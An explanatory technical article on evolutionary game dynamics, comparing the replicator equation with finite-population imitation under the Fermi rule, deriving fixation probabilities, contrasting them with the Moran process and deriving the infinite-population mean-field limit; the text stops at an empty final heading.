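# Fixation Probabilities under the Fermi Rule and Their Relation to Replicator Dynamics in Games with Several Strategies

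## What does each of the two models say about a population playing a game?

Evolutionary game theory studies populations whose members play a game and earn payoffs that depend on their own strategy and on everyone else's. Strategies with higher payoffs spread even if no player reasons about the game, either because successful players leave more offspring or because other players imitate them.

Researchers commonly describe the process with one of two models. In the replicator equation, the population is infinite and each strategy's share changes smoothly, with no randomness. In the other model, the population is finite and players copy one another one at a time, usually but not always adopting the strategy of someone who earns more. The Fermi rule gives the probability that one player copies another. Both models use the same payoffs, but their predictions differ for some games.

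### Games and social dilemmas

In a symmetric two-player game both players choose from the same list of strategies, and a player's payoff depends only on the two choices, not on who makes them. With two strategies, cooperate (C) and defect (D), a payoff matrix of four numbers describes the whole game:

| | against C | against D |
|---|---|---|
| C earns | R | S |
| D earns | T | P |

R is the reward for mutual cooperation, and P is the punishment for mutual defection. T is the temptation to defect against a cooperator, and S is the "sucker's payoff" for a cooperator who meets a defector.

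The game is a social dilemma if mutual cooperation gives a higher payoff than mutual defection (R > P) but a player can sometimes do better by defecting, because T > R, P > S, or both. In the Prisoner's Dilemma (T > R > P > S) both inequalities hold, so defection gives the higher payoff whatever the partner does. In the Stag Hunt (R > T > P > S) only P > S holds, so it is best to do whatever the partner does. Two hunters can bring down a stag together, but a hunter who goes after it alone gets nothing. In the Snowdrift game (T > R > S > P), also known as Hawk-Dove or Chicken, only T > R holds, so it is best to do the opposite of what the partner does. Two drivers are stuck behind a snowdrift, and each would rather the other did the shovelling but would shovel alone rather than stay stuck.

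In their basic form, both models assume a well-mixed population, in which everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else, so a strategy's expected payoff depends only on how common each strategy is.

### The replicator equation

Let x_i be the share of the population that plays strategy i, π_i the average payoff of those players, and ⟨π⟩ the average payoff of the whole population. The replicator equation is

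dx_i/dt = x_i (π_i − ⟨π⟩).

Under replicator dynamics, a strategy's share grows at a rate equal to its payoff minus the population's average. Traulsen and Hauert (2009) interpret this growth in two ways in *Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics*. In a genetic setting, individuals reproduce at a rate proportional to their fitness. In a cultural setting, they imitate better-performing players with a probability proportional to the payoff they expect to gain.

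For two strategies one number is enough, the share x of cooperators. Cooperators earn π_C = Rx + S(1 − x), defectors earn π_D = Tx + P(1 − x), and the population average is xπ_C + (1 − x)π_D. Putting these in gives

dx/dt = x(1 − x)(π_C − π_D).

A rest point is a value of x at which nothing changes. The two single-strategy populations, x = 0 and x = 1, are always rest points. A third exists where cooperators and defectors earn the same, at

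x∗ = (S − P)/(T + S − R − P),

provided that this value lies strictly between 0 and 1. Stability depends on the sign of π_C − π_D, which is a straight line in x running from S − P at x = 0 to R − T at x = 1. That leaves three generic cases:

- In a dominance game the line stays on one side of zero. One strategy always earns more, and the population moves to it from any mixture.
- In a coordination game the line starts below zero and ends above it. The commoner strategy earns more (with the dividing line at x∗, which need not be one half), so x∗ is unstable and the population ends up at whichever end its starting point favours.
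- In a coexistence game the line starts above zero and ends below it. The rarer strategy earns more, again relative to x∗. Any departure from x∗ corrects itself, and the mixture is stable.

If R = T and S = P the two strategies always earn the same, and every value of x is a rest point.

Each class contains one of the three dilemmas. Traulsen, Nowak and Pacheco (2006), in *Stochastic Dynamics of Invasion and Fixation*, illustrate the Prisoner's Dilemma with R = 3, S = 1, T = 4 and P = 2, and reordering these four values gives the other two games.

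| Game | Type | R, S, T, P | π_C − π_D | Where the replicator equation leads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | dominance | 3, 1, 4, 2 | −1 | everyone defects |
| Stag Hunt | coordination | 4, 1, 3, 2 | 2x − 1 | everyone cooperates if x starts above 1/2, everyone defects if it starts below |
| Snowdrift | coexistence | 3, 2, 4, 1 | 1 − 2x | half cooperate, half defect |

In a coordination game, the risk-dominant strategy is the one with the larger range of favourable starting points. Cooperation is risk-dominant when R + S > T + P. In the Stag Hunt above, the two sums are equal, so neither strategy is risk-dominant.

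Two older ideas from game theory describe the same outcomes without any dynamics. A strategy is a Nash equilibrium if no other strategy earns more against it than it earns against itself. It is evolutionarily stable if every mutant strategy either earns less against it than it earns against itself, or earns the same but does worse against other mutants than the resident strategy does. *Evolutionary games on graphs* (2006), a tutorial review for physicists, covers the folk theorem of evolutionary game theory, a set of results that links these ideas to the replicator equation. Every Nash equilibrium is a rest point, every stable rest point is a Nash equilibrium, and a strict Nash equilibrium (one where any deviation lowers the deviator's payoff) attracts all nearby populations. Defection is a strict equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma, and in the Stag Hunt both pure strategies are strict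 equilibria. In Snowdrift neither pure strategy is an equilibrium of this kind, and the stable equilibrium is to cooperate with probability x∗.

Doubling every payoff doubles the speed of the flow but leaves its paths unchanged. A strategy whose share is zero stays at zero. With three strategies, the state of the population is a point in a triangle, and with four, a point in a tetrahedron. The flow can then settle down, run in closed cycles or, in higher dimensions, behave chaotically.

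### A finite population and the Fermi rule

Now take N players, of whom j cooperate. Each player's payoff is the average over games with the other N − 1, with no play against oneself:

π_C = [(j − 1)R + (N − j)S]/(N − 1) and π_D = [jT + (N − j − 1)P]/(N − 1).

(Some papers add payoffs up instead of averaging them, which makes every payoff difference N − 1 times larger. Traulsen and colleagues do this, so their selection intensity of 0.05 in a population of 20 amounts to 0.95 with averaged payoffs.)

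At each time step chance picks two players, a focal player and a role model. The focal player compares payoffs and copies the role model's strategy with probability

1/(1 + exp(−β(model's payoff − own payoff))).

This is the Fermi rule, and the whole procedure is called pairwise comparison. If the two players use the same strategy, copying changes nothing. Otherwise, the number of cooperators rises by one, falls by one or stays the same in each step.

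The parameter β ≥ 0 is the intensity of selection. At β = 0, payoffs have no effect, and the focal player copies the role model with probability 1/2. At β = 1, a focal player who earns one unit less than the role model copies with probability 0.73, and one who earns one unit more still copies with probability 0.27. At β = 10, the probability of copying a role model who earns one unit less is below one in twenty thousand. As β goes to infinity, players copy only those who earn more. Traulsen and Hauert point out that only the order of the payoffs then matters, so an arbitrarily small advantage has the same effect as a huge one. Multiplying all payoffs by a constant is the same as multiplying β by it, so the scale of the payoffs can change outcomes under the Fermi rule, whereas in replicator dynamics it changes only the speed of the flow.

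Once all N players use the same strategy, they have no other strategy to copy, so without mutation the population never changes. A state that a process can enter but never leave is called absorbing. With two strategies, C and D, the only absorbing states are all-C and all-D. A strategy reaches fixation when it takes over the entire population. The fixation probability ρ(i→j) is the chance that a single j-player's strategy takes over a population in which everyone else plays i. For example, ρ(D→C) is the chance that cooperation takes over from one cooperator among N − 1 defectors.

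For any finite β, one of the two strategies is certain to reach fixation. From any mixed state there is some chance, possibly tiny, that a run of copying in one direction will make the population uniform within N − 1 steps. If that chance is at least p > 0 from every mixed state, the probability that the population is still mixed after m blocks of N − 1 steps is at most (1 − p)^m, which shrinks to zero as m grows. The argument requires a finite β because it relies on players sometimes copying a role model with a lower payoff.

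The simplest fixation probability to find is the one at β = 0. Suppose each of the N players carries a label, and that copying a strategy means copying the label as well. Eventually one label is left. Since payoffs play no part, no label has an advantage, so each has the same chance of being the survivor, and N equal chances that add up to one are each 1/N. A single neutral mutant therefore takes over with probability 1/N, or 5% in a population of 20, and k of them do so with probability k/N. Biologists call this undirected wandering neutral drift. The result does not depend on the Fermi rule: Traulsen and Hauert note that any random walk between the two uniform states gives it, as long as a step up and a step down are equally likely from every mixed state. This makes 1/N the natural benchmark for whether selection helps or hinders a mutant. (The replicator equation has nothing comparable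 to offer, since with equal payoffs the shares simply stay where they are.)

### Where the models come from

Evolutionary game theory began in the early 1970s, when John Maynard Smith and George Price introduced the evolutionarily stable strategy. In 1978, Peter Taylor and Leo Jonker added dynamics with what is now called the replicator equation.

The Fermi rule has a more complicated history. Its formula is the Fermi function of statistical physics, with β in place of an inverse temperature, and papers on the rule often cite Lawrence Blume's *The Statistical Mechanics of Strategic Interaction* (1993), which studies players on a lattice who interact directly only with a few neighbours. Blume's players, however, respond to their neighbours rather than copy them. In the version of the model in his sequel, *The Statistical Mechanics of Best-Response Strategy Revision* (1993), each player revises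 her action at random moments, choosing a response to what her neighbours are doing. The logit rule is a noisy form of this choice, in which a player picks each available strategy with probability proportional to exp(β × its payoff). With two strategies, it reduces exactly to the Fermi formula. Even so, *An Analysis of Logit Learning with the r-Lambert Function* (2024) calls the logit rule "fundamentally different" from imitation. The difference is decisive for fixation, because a logit player can choose a strategy that nobody currently uses, so lost strategies come back and no state is absorbing.

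The copying rule appears in Szabó and Tőke's *Evolutionary prisoner's dilemma game on a square lattice* (1998). A randomly chosen player picks one neighbour and adopts that neighbour's strategy with the Fermi probability, written with a noise level K that corresponds to 1/β. Szabó and Tőke chose the rule partly because it suited the approximation method they wanted to use alongside their simulations. All-C and all-D were absorbing in their model too. Cooperators and defectors coexisted over an intermediate range of temptations, helped by the cooperators' ability to form clusters, which they can't do in a well-mixed population.

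Fixation probabilities entered game theory separately, through the Moran process from population genetics. In this process, one individual reproduces with probability proportional to its fitness, and its offspring replaces a random member of the population. *Emergence of cooperation and evolutionary stability in finite populations* (Nowak, Sasaki and colleagues, 2004) let game payoffs contribute to fitness and compared a single mutant's fixation probability with 1/N. Its intensity of selection has a maximum, reached when fitness equals payoff. Two years later, Traulsen and colleagues combined the two lines of work by applying the Fermi rule to a finite, well-mixed population. They derived a formula for the fixation probability that holds for any β and any starting number of cooperators.

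The rule has stayed in use since, but the symbol for the intensity of selection varies. *Cost-effective external interference for promoting the evolution of cooperation* uses β, Traulsen and Hauert use w, and *Effects of Stochastic Games on Evolutionary Dynamics in Structured Populations* (2026) uses δ in a model where players copy their neighbours on a network.

### Two answers for the Snowdrift game

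Under the replicator equation with the Snowdrift payoffs from the table (R = 3, S = 2, T = 4 and P = 1), any population that contains both strategies moves towards half cooperators and half defectors and stays there permanently. The uniform populations are also rest points, but they are unstable, because even the smallest share of the missing strategy grows once it is added.

In a population of 20 under the Fermi rule, selection favors the same direction of change. Payoffs are equal at 9 cooperators, rather than 10, because individuals don't play against themselves. Cooperators earn more below that number, and defectors earn more above it. But selection only makes changes in that direction more likely. With 19 cooperators and one defector, the defector earns about 1.05 more than each cooperator, yet at β = 1 there is about a one-in-four chance that the next change in the population is the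 defector becoming a cooperator. Defection then can't return, even though a defector would do well among cooperators, because there is nobody left to copy it from.

In the finite model, all 20 players are certain to end up using the same strategy, though this may take an extremely long time. The same is true for every finite population and every finite β. Under the replicator equation with the same payoffs, cooperators and defectors coexist forever. Traulsen and colleagues drew attention to this conflict in 2006.

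## How is a fixation probability under the Fermi rule calculated?

In a population with two strategies, the number j of cooperators changes by at most one per step, so the population follows a random walk between all-D (j = 0) and all-C (j = N). The probability that it ends at all-C depends on the ratio of the probability of a step up to that of a step down at each j in between. Under the Fermi rule, this ratio is simple enough to give an exact formula for the fixation probability.

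### The odds of a step up or down

Write Δ_j for the payoff difference π_C − π_D when there are j cooperators. The number of cooperators rises by one if the focal player is a defector, which has probability (N − j)/N, the role model is a cooperator, which has probability j/N, and the focal player copies. The probability of a step up is therefore

T_j⁺ = (j/N) × ((N − j)/N) × 1/(1 + exp(−βΔ_j)).

For a step down, a cooperator must copy a defector. The payoff difference then has the opposite sign:

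T_j⁻ = (j/N) × ((N − j)/N) × 1/(1 + exp(+βΔ_j)).

The first two factors cancel in the ratio of the two probabilities. Since 1 + exp(−x) equals exp(−x) × (1 + exp(x)), what remains is

γ_j = T_j⁻/T_j⁺ = exp(−βΔ_j).

If cooperators earn one unit less than defectors and β = 1, a step down is e ≈ 2.7 times as likely as a step up. (These formulas let a player draw itself as role model, which has no effect. If the draw excludes the focal player, both probabilities grow by the factor N/(N − 1) and the ratio stays the same.)

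### From single steps to fixation

Let φ_k be the probability that cooperation takes over from k cooperators. Then φ_0 = 0, φ_N = 1, and φ_1 is the fixation probability ρ(D→C). One step from state j leads to j − 1, to j + 1 or back to j, so

φ_j = T_j⁻ φ_{j−1} + (1 − T_j⁻ − T_j⁺) φ_j + T_j⁺ φ_{j+1}.

Collecting terms and dividing by T_j⁺ gives

φ_{j+1} − φ_j = γ_j (φ_j − φ_{j−1}).

The left side is the amount that one more cooperator adds to the chance of fixation, and it is γ_j times the amount that the previous cooperator added. The first cooperator adds φ_1, the second adds γ_1φ_1, the third γ_1γ_2φ_1, and so on. All N amounts together must add up to φ_N − φ_0 = 1, and this fixes φ_1:

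φ_1 = 1/(1 + γ_1 + γ_1γ_2 + … + γ_1γ_2⋯γ_{N−1}).

Traulsen and Hauert carry out this derivation for any process in which the number of players with a given strategy changes by at most one at a time. The Fermi rule comes in only at the end, where it turns the products into sums inside an exponential. Write

E_i = exp(−β(Δ_1 + Δ_2 + … + Δ_i)), with E_0 = 1.

Adding up the first k amounts then gives the probability for any starting number:

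φ_k = (E_0 + E_1 + … + E_{k−1}) / (E_0 + E_1 + … + E_{N−1}).

At β = 0 every E_i is 1, so φ_k = k/N, the neutral result. For a single cooperator, φ_1 depends only on the denominator. The difference Δ_1 enters every term of the denominator except E_0, while Δ_{N−1} enters only the last, so cooperators' payoffs when they are rare influence φ_1 more than their payoffs when they are common.

The same sum also gives the probability that a single defector takes over from cooperators. That happens exactly when N − 1 cooperators fail to take over, so ρ(C→D) = 1 − φ_{N−1}, which is E_{N−1} divided by the same denominator. The ratio of the two fixation probabilities is therefore a single exponential:

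ρ(C→D)/ρ(D→C) = exp(−β(Δ_1 + Δ_2 + … + Δ_{N−1})).

A program can calculate the fixation probability quickly by keeping a running product. Hindersin, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Computation and Simulation of Evolutionary Game Dynamics in Finite Populations*, point out that a naive program computes every product from scratch and evaluates N(N − 1)/2 ratios, or 190 for a population of 20. Storing the product reduces the number of evaluations to N − 1, or 19.

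### Two shorter formulas

In a two-player game with averaged payoffs, the payoff difference is a straight line in j:

Δ_j = uj + v, with u = (R − S − T + P)/(N − 1) and v = (NS − NP − R + P)/(N − 1).

The sum Δ_1 + … + Δ_i then equals ui(i + 1)/2 + vi.

If u = 0, cooperators and defectors differ by the same amount Δ = v whatever the mix. Game theorists call this condition equal gains from switching, because changing strategy alters a player's payoff by the same amount against either kind of partner. Each E_i is then exp(−βΔ) times the one before it, and the geometric series adds up to

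φ_k = (1 − exp(−βΔk)) / (1 − exp(−βΔN)).

Population geneticists know this expression as the fixation probability of k mutants whose fitness is always exp(βΔ) times that of the residents. The formula is exact, although Traulsen and colleagues (2006) give an error of order 1/N² for it. That error applies only to the approximation they use when u is not zero.

In that case the exponent is quadratic in i, so the terms E_i lie on a Gaussian curve (or, for u < 0, on an inverted one). Replacing the sum of terms by the area under the curve from −1/2 to k − 1/2 gives

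φ_k ≈ [erf(ξ_k) − erf(ξ_0)] / [erf(ξ_N) − erf(ξ_0)], with ξ_k = √(β/(2u)) × (uk + v).

Here erf is the error function, erf(x) = (2/√π) ∫₀ˣ exp(−y²) dy. In coexistence games u is negative, so the square root is imaginary. *Pairwise comparison and selection temperature in evolutionary game dynamics* (Traulsen, Pacheco and Nowak, 2007) shows that the imaginary unit then cancels between numerator and denominator, so the fixation probability is still real.

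In the Stag Hunt from the previous section (R = 4, S = 1, T = 3, P = 2), with N = 20 and β = 0.95, ten cooperators have a fixation probability of 0.376 by the exact sum and 0.377 by the approximation. For a single cooperator, the values are 0.00051 and 0.00053, an error of about 4%. Since the exact sum has only N terms, the approximation is more useful for analysis than for computing numbers.

### A Prisoner's Dilemma with 20 players

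The Prisoner's Dilemma of the 2006 paper has R = 3, S = 1, T = 4 and P = 2, with N = 20. Here R − S − T + P = 0, so the simple formula applies. Payoffs in that paper are sums over the 19 games that each player plays, and the difference is

Δ = (j − 1) × 3 + (20 − j) × 1 − j × 4 − (19 − j) × 2 = −21

for every j. Cooperating instead of defecting costs one unit per game, or 19 in total. The other two units arise because players do not meet themselves: a cooperator's partners include one cooperator fewer and one defector more than a defector's partners do, and a cooperating partner is worth two units more than a defecting one.

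With β = 0.01, the product βΔ is −0.21. For one cooperator among 19 defectors,

φ_1 = (exp(0.21) − 1)/(exp(4.2) − 1) = 0.2337/65.69 ≈ 0.0036.

A single cooperator among 19 defectors has a fixation probability about one fourteenth of the neutral benchmark of 0.05. Ten cooperators take over with probability 1/(1 + exp(2.1)) ≈ 0.11, compared with 0.5 under neutral drift. A single defector among 19 cooperators has a fixation probability of 0.19, 54 times that of the single cooperator. It still fails about four times in five, because a lone defector can easily switch by chance before anyone copies it.

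These probabilities fall steeply as selection strengthens. At β = 0.1, a single cooperator has a fixation probability of about 4 × 10⁻¹⁸. Traulsen and colleagues checked their formulas against simulations, with 10,000 runs for each starting number of cooperators. They chose a population of only 20 to make this a hard test of the approximation, and the simulated frequencies agreed closely with the formulas. Traulsen and colleagues concluded that cooperators have a reasonable chance of fixation only under very weak selection, such as β = 0.01.

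### Why β needs a payoff convention

Averaging the same payoffs over the 19 games gives Δ = −21/19 ≈ −1.105. To obtain the same fixation probabilities, β must be 19 times as large, which makes it 0.19. The product βΔ is then −0.21 in both cases. Leaving β at 0.01 while switching from sums to averages describes a different population:

| Payoffs | β | βΔ | One cooperator takes over | Ten cooperators take over |
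|---|---|---|---|---|
| summed | 0.01 | −0.21 | 0.0036 | 0.11 |
| averaged | 0.19 | −0.21 | 0.0036 | 0.11 |
| averaged | 0.01 | −0.011 | 0.045 | 0.47 |
| summed | 0.19 | −3.99 | 1.2 × 10⁻³³ | 4.7 × 10⁻¹⁸ |
| either | 0 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.5 |

A reader who sees "β = 0.01" cannot tell whether cooperation is nearly neutral or at a fourteenfold disadvantage without knowing whether payoffs are averaged or summed. The gap widens as the population size N grows, because the influence of a fixed β on each act of copying stays roughly constant with averaged payoffs but increases in proportion to N − 1 with summed payoffs.

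Traulsen and Hauert's review contains a mistake of this kind. They average payoffs, but their version of the error-function formula has an extra factor N − 1 under the square root. The factor would be right if β multiplied summed payoffs. With averages, the formula gives wrong values and is inconsistent with their own formula for a constant payoff difference.

In a well-mixed population the conversion is always possible, because everyone plays the same number of games. *Evolutionary Game Dynamics in Populations with Heterogenous Structures* (Maciejewski, Fu and Hauert, 2014) extends this to any population in which all positions are equivalent. Summing payoffs instead of averaging them then only multiplies the strength of selection by the number of interactions. On networks where some players have many more neighbours than others, no single factor converts between the two. Summing favours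 well-connected players there, and heterogeneous networks that promote cooperation when payoffs are summed can stop doing so when they are averaged.

Current work on well-mixed populations often uses averaged payoffs. For example, *Network Reciprocity Shapes Evolutionary Cybersecurity Dynamics* (2026) combines them with the Fermi rule to compute fixation probabilities between pairs of strategies in a four-strategy game.

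### Which features of the Fermi rule matter

The derivation uses the copying rule only through the ratio γ_j. Suppose that every player ignores half of all opportunities to copy. Steps up and down both become half as frequent, their ratio stays the same, and so does every fixation probability, although the process takes twice as long. Wu, Bauer and colleagues (2015), in *Fitness-based models and pairwise comparison models of evolutionary games are typically different*, describe the whole family of such rules. Let g(x) be the probability of copying a role model, where x is β times the model's payoff advantage. Any rule of the form

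g(x) = h(x)/(1 + exp(−x))

leads to the same fixation probabilities, provided that h(x) = h(−x) and that g is an increasing function with values between 0 and 1. The Fermi rule is the member of this family for which g(x) + g(−x) = 1.

For weak selection even less of the rule matters. If Nβ is small and payoffs are of order one, the formula for a single cooperator reduces to

φ_1 ≈ 1/N + β(N − 1)((N + 1)u + 3v)/(6N).

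Wu, Altrock and colleagues (2010), in *Universality of weak selection*, expanded fixation probabilities in powers of β for general copying rules. After a suitable rescaling of β, all rules agree in the β and β² terms and first differ in the β³ term, as long as players sometimes copy an equally successful role model and the copying probability has a positive slope where payoffs are equal. The slope condition excludes some rules that look reasonable, such as one where copying depends on the cube of the payoff difference, through 1/(1 + exp(−x³)). Under this rule, the β and β² terms both vanish, and standard results for weak selection, such as the one-third law, no longer hold in general.

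Whether selection is weak enough for the approximation depends on the payoff effect accumulated over the whole path to fixation, so β alone can be misleading. In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, with averaged payoffs and β = 0.01, the approximation gives 0.0448, close to the exact 0.0449. With β = 0.19 it gives about −0.05, which is impossible for a probability. The accumulated effect in that case is 20 × 0.21 = 4.2, which is far from small, even though the same selection is written as β = 0.01 when payoffs are summed.

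### Comparison with the Moran process

In the Moran process, where players reproduce in proportion to fitness, let cooperators have fitness f_C and defectors f_D. The number of cooperators rises when a cooperator's offspring replaces a defector:

T_j⁺ = [jf_C/(jf_C + (N − j)f_D)] × (N − j)/N.

A step down has probability [(N − j)f_D/(jf_C + (N − j)f_D)] × j/N. Dividing this by the probability of a step up gives γ_j = f_D/f_C, and the rest of the derivation is unchanged.

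Whether the two processes agree depends on how payoffs translate into fitness. With exponential fitness, f = exp(βπ), the ratio f_D/f_C is exp(−βΔ_j), as under the Fermi rule, so the two processes have the same fixation probabilities for every game and every β. *Frequency-dependent returns in nonlinear public goods games* (Hauert and McAvoy, 2024) connects them through imitation. If a player copies a role model with probability equal to the model's fitness divided by the sum of both players' fitnesses, exponential fitness gives the Fermi rule.

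With linear fitness, f = 1 + βπ, the ratio is (1 + βπ_D)/(1 + βπ_C), which is close to 1 − βΔ_j only when β is small. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with averaged payoffs and β = 0.01, a single cooperator takes over with probability 0.0450 in the Moran process and 0.0449 under the Fermi rule. At β = 0.19, the probabilities are 0.0089 and 0.0036. Under strong selection, the results can differ qualitatively. Wu, Bauer and colleagues consider payoffs that do not depend on the composition of the population. If a mutant always earns 1 and residents always earn 1/2, the mutant's fixation probability approaches 1 under the Fermi rule as β grows. With linear fitness, it approaches about 1/2 in all but the smallest populations, because the mutant's fitness is never more than twice a resident's.

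They then asked which pairs of processes always agree. Their proof starts from games with constant payoffs, where γ is the same in every state and φ_1 = 1/(1 + γ + γ² + … + γ^{N−1}). A larger γ always means a smaller φ_1, so two processes with equal fixation probabilities must have equal γ. For all payoffs x and y, already multiplied by β, this requires

f(x)/f(y) = g(x − y)/g(y − x).

The right side depends only on the difference x − y, so the left side must too, and among increasing fitness functions only exponentials have this property. If we also require g(x) + g(−x) = 1, the Fermi rule is the only rule that can be paired with exponential fitness. Other pairs can agree for a particular game, but not for all games and all intensities of selection.

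Linear fitness does have a matching imitation rule if players may respond to both payoffs separately instead of only to their difference. It is the rule just described, in which the probability of copying is the role model's fitness divided by the sum of the two players' fitnesses. This rule differs from the Fermi rule. Wu, Bauer and colleagues show that each fitness function again has just one matching rule among those that compare some increasing function of the two payoffs and whose copying probabilities in the two directions add up to one. They conclude that modellers should not treat fitness-based and imitation-based processes as interchangeable outside weak selection, even in well-mixed populations.

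*Fixation times in evolutionary games under weak selection* (2008) shows that the Moran process and the Fermi rule have the same fixation probabilities to first order in β but different fixation times. Without selection, a mutant that takes over needs on average N(N − 1) steps in the Moran process and 2N(N − 1) under the Fermi rule, or 380 and 760 steps for N = 20. The Fermi rule takes twice as long because, without selection, half of all encounters between different strategies lead to no copying.

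*Complete strategy spaces reveal hidden pathways to cooperation* (2025) calls its update a Moran process, but the procedure it describes, with a focal individual, a role model and the Fermi function, is pairwise comparison. A Moran process with exponential fitness would give the same fixation probabilities, but one with linear fitness would not.

### Adding a constant to every payoff

Under the Fermi rule, adding ten to every player's payoff has no effect because payoff differences stay the same. In the Moran process with exponential fitness, the same change multiplies everyone's fitness by exp(10β), and this factor cancels in the reproduction probabilities.

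With linear fitness, by contrast, adding a constant to all payoffs changes the fixation probability. In the same Prisoner's Dilemma with 20 players, if fitness equals the average payoff, which is the limit of linear fitness for very strong selection, a single cooperator takes over with probability 0.000033. Adding 10 to all four payoffs raises this probability to 0.019. The game is strategically the same, but a disadvantage of about one unit matters less when everyone earns more than ten. Subtracting a constant can make fitness negative, which leaves the process undefined, so models with linear fitness must limit β whenever payoffs can be negative.

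McAvoy, Rao and Hauert (2021), in *Intriguing effects of selection intensity on the evolution of prosocial behaviors*, require that adding the same constant to every payoff has no effect on selection. They add four milder conditions: reproductive capacity is never negative, never falls as payoff rises, changes continuously with payoff, and depends on payoff only through its product with the intensity of selection. Only the exponential function meets all five conditions, up to a rescaling of β. This gives a reason for choosing exponential fitness beyond mathematical convenience, but it is only as strong as the requirement about the constant. That requirement is natural if the constant stands for wealth that everyone shares and that plays no part in competition, but less so if success depends on relative differences, so that one extra unit of food matters more to animals that find two units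 a day than to animals that find a hundred. Linear fitness captures that effect, while the Fermi rule and exponential fitness exclude it.

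## What does the Fermi rule become when the population is infinitely large?

In a population of a million, one act of copying changes a strategy's share by one millionth. Over many such steps the random fluctuations largely cancel, and the shares follow their average change, which is described by the mean-field equation. For the Fermi rule this equation resembles the replicator equation, and under weak selection the two coincide. At higher β they have the same rest points, but with three or more strategies they can lead from the same starting shares to different long-run outcomes.

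### From single steps to an equation

Suppose there are several strategies with shares x_1, x_2 and so on. As with two strategies, a j-player becomes an i-player in one step with probability x_i x_j/(1 + exp(−β(π_i − π_j))). The opposite switch has probability x_i x_j/(1 + exp(+β(π_i − π_j))). To find the net flow from j to i, subtract one from the other, using the identity

1/(1 + exp(−z)) − 1/(1 + exp(z)) = tanh(z/2).

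The hyperbolic tangent, tanh, is an S-shaped function that passes through zero with slope 1 and levels off at −1 and +1. Adding up the flows from all other strategies, and counting N steps as one unit of time, gives the mean-field equation:

dx_i/dt = x_i Σ_j x_j tanh(β(π_i − π_j)/2).

The shares always add up to one, because strategy j loses whatever share strategy i gains from it. In the limit, payoffs depend only on the shares, because excluding play against oneself changes each payoff by an amount of order 1/N, which vanishes.

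With two strategies, the equation is dx/dt = x(1 − x) tanh(β(π_C − π_D)/2). Traulsen and colleagues derived it in the paper that applied the Fermi rule to well-mixed populations. Bladon, Galla and McKane (2010), in *Evolutionary dynamics, intrinsic noise and cycles of co-operation*, give an equation for any number of strategies and several copying rules, and note that the Fermi rule does not lead to the replicator equation. *Mean extinction times in cyclic coevolutionary rock-paper-scissors dynamics* (2010) calls its infinite-population limit a "nonlinear replicator equation".

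### When the replicator equation appears

For small z, tanh(z) is close to z. If β times every payoff difference is small, the mean-field equation becomes

dx_i/dt ≈ (β/2) x_i Σ_j x_j (π_i − π_j) = (β/2) x_i (π_i − ⟨π⟩).

This is the replicator equation with time rescaled by β/2. At β = 0.01, the population takes 200 units of time to change as much as it would in one unit under the replicator equation.

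Some applied work puts the match at β = 1 instead. LaCroix and Mohseni (2021), in *The Tragedy of the AI Commons*, model whether AI researchers follow voluntary ethics guidelines, and they write in a footnote that an intensity of 1 "gives us back the replicator dynamic". That is incorrect. Nothing special happens at β = 1, whose meaning depends on the units of payoff anyway. (Their results do not depend on the remark, because they calculate them from the finite process at an intensity of 5.)

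The error matters most with three or more strategies. Suppose that 10% of players use strategy A, 30% use B and 60% use C, and that A earns 4 more than B and 1.5 less than C. A's payoff is then 0.3 × 4 − 0.6 × 1.5 = 0.3 above the population's average, so A's share grows under the replicator equation. At β = 1, however, A's growth rate under the mean-field equation is 0.3 × tanh(2) − 0.6 × tanh(0.75) ≈ −0.09, so its share shrinks. A's large advantage over B raises its growth rate little more than a moderate one would, because the probability of copying can't exceed 1.

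With only two strategies, the mean-field and replicator equations always move the population in the same direction and differ only in speed. Traulsen and Hauert illustrate convergence to the replicator equation with simulations of the Fermi rule at β = 1. In their game, strategy A earns 2 against A and 5 against B, while B earns 1 against A and 3 against B, and A starts at 20% of the population. After four units of time, the mean-field equation puts A at 76%. The replicator equation gives 82% with time rescaled by β/2 and 98% without rescaling. As the population grows, the simulations get closer to 76%, not to either replicator value.

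### Copying rules with other limits

In the Moran process, each player's chance of reproducing depends on the fitness of the whole population. Traulsen, Claussen and Hauert (2005), in *Coevolutionary Dynamics*, considered this an unrealistic demand for information in many situations and proposed a rule that needs only local information. In their local update process, a focal player copies a role model with probability

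1/2 + (w/2) × (model's payoff − own payoff)/Δπ_max,

where Δπ_max is the largest possible payoff difference and w lies between 0 and 1. The net flow between two strategies is then proportional to their payoff difference. Averaging these differences over the population gives exactly π_i − ⟨π⟩, so the limit is the replicator equation at every intensity of selection, with time rescaled by w/Δπ_max.

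The linear rule and the Fermi rule can both describe players with a random reluctance to switch. *Deterministic Approximation of Stochastic Evolution in Games* (Benaïm and Weibull, 2003) discusses a model in which a player copies a role model if the payoff advantage exceeds a random threshold. If the threshold is uniformly distributed over a range that covers all possible payoff differences, the player follows the linear rule, which leads to the replicator equation. If the threshold instead has a logistic distribution with scale 1/β, the probability of copying is the Fermi function. The equation for a large population therefore depends on the distribution of the threshold, even though the randomness in individual decisions has averaged out.

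The Moran process leads to the adjusted replicator equation,

dx_i/dt = x_i (f_i − ⟨f⟩)/⟨f⟩,

where f is fitness and ⟨f⟩ its population average. With linear fitness, f_i − ⟨f⟩ is proportional to π_i − ⟨π⟩. Dividing by ⟨f⟩ changes the speed from one moment to the next but leaves the path of a single population unchanged.

When two populations interact, each has its own average fitness, and the paths they follow can change too. Traulsen, Claussen and Hauert show this with Richard Dawkins's Battle of the Sexes, a game in which males are faithful or philandering and females are coy or fast. Each sex's best strategy depends on what the other sex does, so it keeps changing. Under the standard replicator equation, the populations follow closed cycles around an even mixture, while under the adjusted equation they spiral into it. In finite populations, Traulsen and colleagues found that the local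 update process always drifts outward on average, whereas the Moran process drifts outward below a critical population size and inward above it. The Fermi rule's mean-field equation gives closed cycles at every β. Each sex's payoff difference depends only on the other sex's shares, so the variables separate and a conserved quantity exists, as it does for the replicator equation.

A Moran process with exponential fitness, f = exp(βπ), has the same fixation probabilities as the Fermi rule in every two-strategy game. Its infinite-population limit is nevertheless different. The net flow from j to i is

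- x_i x_j (f_i − f_j)/(f_i + f_j) under the Fermi rule, and
- x_i x_j (f_i − f_j)/⟨f⟩ in the Moran process.

The different denominators affect only how fast the population changes when there are two strategies, but with three they also weight the flows between pairs differently, which can change where the population goes. All the pairwise fixation probabilities together therefore don't determine the mean-field equation.

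### What stays the same at every β

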